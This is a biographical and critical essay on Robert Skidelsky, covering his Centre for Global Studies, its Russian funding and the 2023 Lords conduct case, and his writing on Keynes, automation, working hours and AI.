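The Centre for Global Studies began as a unit of another think tank, the Social Market Foundation, which became a charity in 1992 with Skidelsky as its first chair. When he resigned in 2002, he took the unit with him to form a separate charity. The unit was originally called the Centre for Post-Collectivist Studies, according to Civil Society's *Charity chair suspended from House of Lords after watchdog probe* (2023). The Charity Commission's *The Centre for Global Studies* gives the new charity's purpose as public education in economics, politics and social science, with special mention of markets and the "social framework within which they operate". This purpose restated the social market idea more than a decade after Owen's party had closed.

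Skidelsky counted 29 books and articles that the Centre supported in twenty years, including five he wrote alone. It organised conferences and symposia, including one in 2018 on the future of work, and made grants to young scholars. Its publications included a blueprint for a British investment bank (2011), the essay collection *Are Markets Moral?* (2014) and a pamphlet against economic sanctions (2022). It also campaigned for universities to teach a wider range of economic theories. In 2019 it helped produce two series of filmed lectures on problems in economics, one by Skidelsky and one by the economist Ha-Joon Chang.

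Most of what is known about the Centre's funding comes from the House of Lords Conduct Committee's *The conduct of Lord Skidelsky* (2023). Skidelsky put the Centre's total income at about £2.4 million, or roughly £120,000 a year. Mikhail Gutseriev, a Russian businessman, was the main donor from 2007 to 2021, and his son Said took over until 2022. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, a New York foundation, contributed from 2012 to 2019. One large donation a year paid the salaries of the staff, usually two people at a time, and 20 people worked for Skidelsky on this basis between 2009 and 2022. They researched his books, briefed him for speeches and committees, organised conferences and kept his diary.

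The British government sanctioned Mikhail Gutseriev on 9 August 2021 for allegedly supporting Alexander Lukashenko's government in Belarus. It sanctioned Said on 29 June 2022. Skidelsky told investigators that Said's donations had ended in May 2022 because of the sanctions, but the government did not sanction Said until the following month.

Skidelsky had a second connection with the family. His author page at Project Syndicate lists him as a non-executive director of the Russian oil company Russneft from 2016 to 2021. Mikhail Gutseriev, who was paying for Skidelsky's research staff, had founded Russneft in 2002. Skidelsky had earlier held similar posts at two other Russian companies, Sistema and Rusnano Capital.

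The order of events suggests that the money did not create Skidelsky's views on Russia. He had opposed NATO over Kosovo in 1999 and started his round table in the early 2000s, and the Centre published a study of Russia's parliamentary elections in 2003, four years before Gutseriev's first donation. But the money did help him keep working and publishing, on Russia and other subjects, and readers of his speeches had good reason to want to know where it came from.

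### The 2023 conduct case

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into the Centre on 8 August 2022. The Charity Commission's *Regulator announces inquiry into London-based educational charity* (2023) gives its main questions as whether the trustees had failed to manage conflicts of interest and whether they or people close to them had received unauthorised benefits. In March 2023 the Commission passed information to Martin Jelley, the House of Lords Commissioner for Standards. Peers must register outside interests so that the public can see what might influence them in Parliament. Jelley found that Skidelsky had broken the code of conduct in five ways:

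- He removed the Centre from his entry in the register in spring 2022, when he meant to close it, and restored it only in May 2023. The charity existed throughout.
- He did not fully register the advances and royalties from his books. He put the advances at £20,000 to £30,000 a book.
- He had not registered the help he received from the Centre's paid staff since at least 2009.
- He used his parliamentary office as the Centre's headquarters for more than twenty years, which by his own estimate saved it about £600,000. In 2019 the Clerk of the Parliaments, the most senior official in the Lords, told him to stop using the address. He changed the registered address the same week, but the staff went on working in the office.
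- He did not tell the Clerk that the Charity Commission was investigating the Centre.

Jelley cleared Skidelsky of misusing the House of Lords Library. The inquiry also revealed that the Centre had paid his wife, who became a trustee in 2018, £7,520 over four years for administrative work. The Centre had also paid his son Edward, a philosopher at Exeter, £25,000 for a year away from teaching to write a book. Skidelsky took no salary, but Jelley concluded that he had benefited from the research behind his books and should have registered the Centre as a financial interest.

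Skidelsky replied that he was an "academic peer". He understood an interest as a stake in the outcome of legislation, and said the Centre had none. It gave him the research help a university would have given him before he retired, and it was integral to his work in Parliament, so he had never thought of it as an outside interest. He added that nobody had objected to his use of the office before 2019, and that the crossbenchers' convenor had given him a room of his own, unusually for a backbencher, because the convenor knew what it was for.

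Jelley accepted the description "academic peer" as accurate but said that the code applied to every member. The defence has a further weakness, because if the Centre's research was integral to Skidelsky's speeches and committee work, the Gutserievs were in effect paying for part of his work as a legislator, which the register exists to disclose. The Centre's annual reports described it as an educational charity and did not mention Parliament. Skidelsky's point about the office is stronger, because he had himself raised the matter with the Clerk.

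Skidelsky accepted the findings but appealed against the penalty, a month's suspension. He called the breaches "technical and inadvertent", offered to apologise and take a training course instead, and objected that Jelley's phrase "lack of contrition" was a theological term. The House of Lords Conduct Committee dismissed the appeal. It thought the sums were too large and the breaches too prolonged to count as minor, and took his insistence that the breaches were inadvertent as a sign that he had not understood them.

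The committee also stated that it had seen no evidence that donors "sought or received any benefit" in return for their money. Jelley had relied on Skidelsky's assurance of this and received nothing that contradicted it. He had interviewed Skidelsky and two former assistants, but not the donors, so the finding leaves their reasons for giving unexplained. On 22 November 2023 the House approved the suspension without a debate (Hansard, 2023).

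Skidelsky (2025) returned to the subject in *Speech in the House of Lords*, when the House revised its code. He asked how any reasonable person could think that occasional income from writing would influence a peer's conduct, "except, of course, for the better". He repeated an objection from the previous October that the code's appeal to personal honour had no effect, since members had to follow the rules whether or not they thought them honourable. He also wanted the House to debate its committee's recommendations before punishing anyone, and wanted investigations to start only from a complaint, never from an anonymous disclosure.

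The request for debates was reasonable, because the House can hardly claim to decide on a penalty that it is not allowed to discuss. Skidelsky's own case is a poor argument for the last proposal. It began with a disclosure, but the disclosure came from a public regulator using its legal powers, and the rule he wanted would have prevented Jelley from acting on it.

The Charity Commission's inquiry continued after the suspension ended. In April 2023 the Commission had replaced the Centre's trustees with two solicitors as interim managers, and the trustees appealed to a tribunal. In September 2025 the solicitors signed the charity's accounts for 2024–25, reposted as *The Centre for Global Studies*. The Centre had carried out no activities for two years. Its income for the year included £95,000 due from Skidelsky and the two other trustees, of which £33,000 was still unpaid in March 2025. The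 accounts contain no explanation of the payment. The Commission normally publishes a report when it closes an inquiry, but no outcome is publicly known for this inquiry or the trustees' appeal.

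## From Keynes's 1930 forecast to automation and AI

### The forecast and the missing leisure

Skidelsky's writing on machines started from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, a short essay that Keynes (1930) published at the beginning of the slump. Keynes asked readers to look past the depression and consider how people would live in a hundred years. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high. That takes less growth than it seems, since annual growth of 1.4 per cent multiplies income by four in a century and 2.1 per cent multiplies it by eight.

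Keynes concluded that the struggle for subsistence would soon be over. People would still need some work to feel content, so they would share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. Until then, they would suffer from what he called technological unemployment, job losses that occur when people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought this was "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He assumed that there would be no important wars and no important increase in population.

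Keynes's guess about income was good. Skidelsky (2024), in *The Machine Age*, a summary of his book of the same name, put average real income per head in rich countries at about $5,000 in 1930 and $25,000 now, in 1990 dollars, a fivefold rise, or roughly 1.7 per cent a year. But full-time hours fell only from about 50 a week to 40.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Someone who earns $25,000 a year working 40 hours a week would earn about $9,400 working 15 hours at the same hourly rate, which is not quite double the 1930 figure. A 15-hour week with an income four to eight times higher would have required output per hour to rise 13- to 27-fold over the century, or by 2.6 to 3.3 per cent a year. Britain's output per hour grew that fast between 1950 and 1973 but has not since. Keynes did not make clear whether he expected the full rise in income and the short week together, but Skidelsky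 read him as promising both. Many people would want more than twice a 1930 income without being greedy, and that alone explains much of why working hours have not fallen as far as Keynes forecast.

### *How Much Is Enough?*

Skidelsky and his son Edward gave a more moral explanation in *How Much Is Enough?* (2012). They argued that people keep working because their wants have no natural limit. People want some things because others have them and some because few can afford them, so one person's purchase gives somebody else a new want. In their view, capitalism intensifies this tendency through advertising and has weakened the customs and religious teaching that once restrained it. They also blamed inequality, which leaves many workers unable to afford a shorter week, and employers' power over hours.

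The Skidelskys contrasted these endless wants with seven basic goods that they believed make up a good life: health, security, respect, personality, harmony with nature, friendship and leisure. By personality they meant the freedom to shape one's own life, and by leisure they meant activity pursued for its own sake, not rest. The list owes more to Aristotle than to Moore, whose ethics Keynes had followed. Governments can affect most of these goods. The Skidelskys proposed a basic income for everyone, a progressive tax on spending, an end to tax relief on advertising, and measures to shorten working hours.

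Liberals have a strong objection to this. A person who would rather work sixty hours a week and buy a boat harms nobody, and it is not obvious why the state should discourage it. The Skidelskys replied that no state is neutral, since a government that pursues growth already favours one way of living. They called their approach "non-coercive paternalism", which would make a good life easier to choose without forcing it on anyone. The reply works for a basic income, which gives people more choice, but less well for the tax on spending, which makes people pay more if they prefer to consume more.

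Skidelsky later listed three things that Keynes had got wrong: he ignored insatiable wants, treated work purely as a burden, and forgot to ask who would receive the gains. The first two charges are unfair to the 1930 essay. Keynes separated absolute needs from the desire to feel superior to other people, and wrote that the second kind "may indeed be insatiable", though he wrongly thought this desire would fade once people had enough. He also dreaded the loss of purpose that leisure would bring, and expected "a general 'nervous breakdown'". The third charge is the strongest. Keynes hoped that people would share the remaining work as widely as possible, but he did not explain what would make employers do so.

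### *Work in the Future*

By 2014 Skidelsky had begun to write about what machines do to the people who work with them. That April, *The Programmed Prospect Before Us* (2014), his review of a book by Simon Head, discussed how smarter machines were making "dumber humans". In February 2018 he gathered economists, historians and computer scientists for a symposium on the future of work, then edited the resulting book, *Work in the Future*, with Nan Craig, programme director at his Centre for Global Studies. In their introduction, Skidelsky and Craig (2020) complained that most discussion of the subject dealt too narrowly with automation. They wanted to know what work had meant to people in the past and how much of it people would want in the future.

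In his own chapter, Skidelsky used the economist David Ricardo to set out the case for machines. In 1817 Ricardo imagined a machine that quadrupled the output of stockings while demand for them only doubled. The stocking trade would dismiss some of its workers, but the capital that had employed them would go into making something else. There would always be buyers for the new product, because the desire for comforts and ornaments had no limit. Four years later, after the worst of the Luddite machine-breaking, Ricardo partly changed his mind. John Barton, a little-known economist, had pointed out that capitalists could spend their profits on more machines instead of more workers. Ricardo now accepted that machinery could make part of the population "redundant", though he thought new investment would re-employ some of them.

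Later economists described several ways job losses might correct themselves. Higher profits could pay for new investment, lower prices could leave customers with money to spend elsewhere, and lower wages could persuade firms to hire again. Skidelsky objected that all of this takes time, and dismissed workers spend less in the meantime, so total demand can fall before the new jobs appear. If one labour-saving invention follows another, short delays can add up to long-term unemployment. Where a few firms dominate a market, they may keep the savings instead of cutting prices.

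Skidelsky presented historical evidence on both sides. Britain's handloom weavers earned 23 shillings a week in 1800 but only 6 shillings in 1830, and their trade lost 240,000 jobs between 1829 and 1860. But Europe's population doubled in the nineteenth century while real income rose greatly and the working week fell from 60 or 70 hours to about 55. Skidelsky added that some 40 million people left Europe between 1890 and 1915, and that without this emigration the continent might well have had a surplus of workers.

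Optimists today rely more on the idea that machines complement people, who will therefore work with them rather than compete against them. Their favourite example was chess, in which a strong player with a computer could beat the computer alone. Skidelsky thought this greatly overestimated human capacity. He argued that machines can improve faster than people can, so a minority will keep up and a large share of the workforce will fall behind. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, which supports his view.

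He also rejected the assumption that work is only a means to consumption, and that more goods can therefore make up for the loss of meaningful work. In the book he wrote with Edward, Skidelsky had attacked Ricardo's assumption that wants are unlimited, but the chapter contains little against it. He concluded that governments should match the pace of change to "the capacity of human society to absorb it". This would mean slowing automation, sharing its gains, keeping up total demand and guaranteeing incomes.

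James Bessen, an economist at Boston University and a former software executive, argued in the same volume that demand decides whether automation destroys jobs. He compared the occupations in the 1950 US census with those of today and found that automation had eliminated only one, the elevator operator. Most machines take over some of the tasks in a job. This makes the product cheaper, and if sales then rise enough, the industry hires more workers. During the nineteenth century machines took over 98 per cent of the labour in weaving a yard of cotton cloth, yet the number of American textile workers grew for decades. Jobs disappeared only in the twentieth century, when people already had plenty of clothes and no longer bought much more cloth when its price fell. More recently, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so American banks opened more of them and employed more tellers.

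Bessen's case is persuasive, but demand per person does not explain all of the growth in textile jobs. Cloth consumption per head rose more than tenfold in the nineteenth century, while the labour needed to make each yard fell to a fiftieth of its earlier level. On those figures, jobs would have fallen if the US population had not also grown about fourteenfold. Some of the extra customers were the emigrants whom Skidelsky counted as Europe's surplus. A rich country with a stable population cannot expect population growth to raise demand in the same way.

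Bessen also accepted much of what worried Skidelsky. He expected automation to be highly disruptive even where it created jobs, because the typesetters who lost their work were not the people who became graphic designers. He thought that demand might be satisfied in many more industries in 30 or 50 years. The two men differed mainly about timing and about what people should want. The new jobs Bessen expected depend on people continuing to buy more. If people followed the Skidelskys' advice and decided that they had enough, automation would destroy more jobs unless everyone also worked less. Skidelsky's programme therefore needed shorter hours for economic as well as moral reasons.

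### A report for the Labour Party

At the end of 2018 John McDonnell, the Labour shadow chancellor, asked Skidelsky to examine whether Parliament could limit working hours by law. In a launch statement, *How to Achieve Shorter Working Hours* (2019), Skidelsky explained that he accepted because he believed in the cause. He wrote the report with Rachel Kay, a researcher at the Centre, and took no money from the party.

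Skidelsky's report *How to achieve shorter working hours* (2019) shows that full-time employees in Britain usually worked 42.5 hours a week in 2018, more than in any other EU country except Greece and Austria. Hours had fallen for more than a century, but the decline stopped around 1980. If the post-war trend had continued, the average would have been about 34 hours.

Skidelsky blamed weaker trade unions, wider inequality, the decline of manufacturing and a collapse in productivity growth, from 3.1 per cent a year between 1950 and 1973 to 0.4 per cent after 2008. In the earlier period, workers could take part of a growing output as free time, and their unions were strong enough to insist on it. He did not blame robots, of which Britain had only 71 for every 10,000 workers, among the fewest in the G7.

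He advised McDonnell against a national limit on working hours. France had introduced a 35-hour week, but exceptions and loopholes soon made it largely ineffective. The BBC's *Four-day work week unrealistic, says Labour-commissioned report* focused on this advice. Skidelsky instead wanted the state to set an example by cutting its own employees' working week to 35 hours over ten years without loss of pay. It would also favour contractors with good hours and conditions, and set up forums where employers and workers in each industry could negotiate over automation. Listed companies would have to forecast how new machinery would affect jobs and hours.

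Skidelsky's most ambitious proposal was a job guarantee, under which the government would offer work, at the national living wage or above, to anyone who could not find it elsewhere. He thought this would make people less afraid of technological unemployment and give them more bargaining power with employers. He compared a full-time wage of about £300 a week with an unemployment benefit of £73. If all 1.29 million registered unemployed had taken a guaranteed job, the extra cost would have been around £15 billion a year, before counting the tax the new workers paid or the cost of organising their work. He admitted that one of the hardest problems would be finding work that was not "pretend".

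In the report he wanted the state to automate its own offices and use its contracts to encourage automation in private firms, because hours can fall without loss of pay only if output per hour rises. This is hard to reconcile with his chapter in *Work in the Future*, published a few months later, in which he wanted to slow automation down. The report is the better guide for a country that, like Britain at the time, invests too little in machines. McDonnell went further than his adviser and promised a 32-hour week within ten years. Labour lost the general election that December.

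### *The Machine Age*

Skidelsky's longest work on the subject, *The Machine Age*, appeared in Britain in November 2023 and in the United States in 2024 as *Mindless*. He began with the Victorian writer Thomas Carlyle, who in 1829 described a "mechanical philosophy" that treated the world as a machine. Skidelsky argued that Europeans applied this outlook first to work and then to society, and eventually saw human beings as something to optimise. He told the history as three stories, about jobs, freedom and survival.

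The story about jobs in *The Machine Age* is a bleaker version of Skidelsky's earlier case. According to Andrei Rogobete's review for CEME, *‘The Machine Age’ by Robert Skidelsky*, he dismissed the usual assurance that training would move displaced workers into better jobs, and expected employment to split into "lovely and lousy" jobs. He had written in an earlier Project Syndicate column that technological unemployment had been rising since the 1980s, but when the book came out he conceded in Big Issue's *Machines made the modern world* that it was so far minimal. By about 2025 he had a new reason for alarm. In talks collected as *Humans and Machines*, he argued that displaced workers had always moved to tasks that nobody had yet automated, but that artificial general intelligence, a system able to do any mental work that people do, could take those jobs too.

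Evidence from 2025 partly supports him. That August, Erik Brynjolfsson, whose optimistic book on racing with machines Skidelsky had criticised, published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. Using American payroll records, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark to official records and ruled out average changes in pay or hours of more than a per cent or two. The American result fits Skidelsky's fear that some groups would fall behind, but neither study shows a general loss of work. Both cover only the first years of AI chatbots, so they do not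 test his claim about machines that could also do the jobs created to replace those lost.

For the second story Skidelsky used the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed in 1786. A governor in a central tower could watch every cell without being seen, so the prisoners would behave as if he were always watching. Skidelsky thought that computers, tracking devices and face recognition had extended this surveillance beyond prison, and that people had accepted it voluntarily for convenience. He considered the state a more sinister watcher than the technology companies, and harder to break up. He had some evidence for the general danger, but he could be too ready to see deliberate planning. A review in The Spectator, *The balance of power between humans and machines* (2023), picked out his belief that banks and governments were phasing out cash to monitor spending, and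 suggested that people's reluctance to handle coins in the pandemic was a more likely reason for the recent decline in cash use.

The third story is about extinction through nuclear war, climate change, engineered pandemics or the failure of networks everyone depends on. Skidelsky did not expect a superintelligent computer to turn on its makers, and the notes to an interview on Keen On America record that he did not yet see AI as an existential threat. He worried more about its use by armies. In his launch lecture, *What we should tell our grandchildren about AI* (Skidelsky, 2023), he gave two reasons why nobody would pause AI research. Scientists believed they could perfect society and could always point to lives that a new technology might save, and governments wanted better weapons than their rivals. He later added that inspectors could identify a nuclear or chemical weapon, but that AI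 was spreading through every part of military life. The difficulty is serious, but he somewhat overstated it, because the largest AI systems need data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could count.

Skidelsky believed that machines lacked conscious experience and an understanding of meaning. A computer can arrange symbols according to rules, but when he looked at the tree outside his window, he was aware of seeing it and had beliefs and feelings about it. He also thought human beings make culture out of their imperfections, so a culture of robots was "a contradiction in terms". He concluded from this that science shows a superintelligent being is impossible. The Spectator reviewer replied, correctly, that science does not show this. Skidelsky's point about experience also does not protect anyone's job, because an employer needs a machine to do the work, and an army needs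 it to hit the target, whether or not it is aware of doing so.

Critics agreed that Skidelsky had read widely but disagreed about how well he had used his reading. The historian David Edgerton, in *Human Says No*, objected that Skidelsky had written about books rather than machines, and that most of those books were not about machines. O'Connell (2023), in *The techno-optimist fallacy*, found the work learned but unfocused, and too cautious in its criticism of capitalism. Rogobete made the opposite complaint, that Skidelsky treated technology almost entirely as a tool of capitalist exploitation and neglected the better working conditions it had brought. Both complaints have some support in the text, since Skidelsky named capitalism as the main force behind modern technology but also thought that technology was inhuman in itself and would remain so under socialism.

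His advice has the same difficulty. In the summary of the book he wrote that people could either look for technical solutions to technology's dangers or depend less on machines. Only the second made human sense to him, but it required a revival of religion alongside science, and he found it inconceivable that this could happen widely enough in time. He fell back on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea of an "optimal crisis", bad enough to change people's minds but not bad enough to kill them all. Nobody can or should try to arrange such a crisis, so his advice gives governments nothing to act on.

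The later talks are more practical. Skidelsky wanted to slow the loss of jobs, plan for their replacement, and use "swingeing wealth taxes" to pay people whose work had shrunk. He now called himself a "neo-Luddite" and argued that innovation had reached the point of diminishing returns. That argument does not fit easily with his warning about general intelligence, because a machine that could do every job would increase output enormously. The two claims are consistent only if extra output no longer adds much to a good life. In 2012 he and Edward had argued this about rich countries, but it is much less convincing for the many people who are still poor, or for patients whose diseases a better machine might cure.
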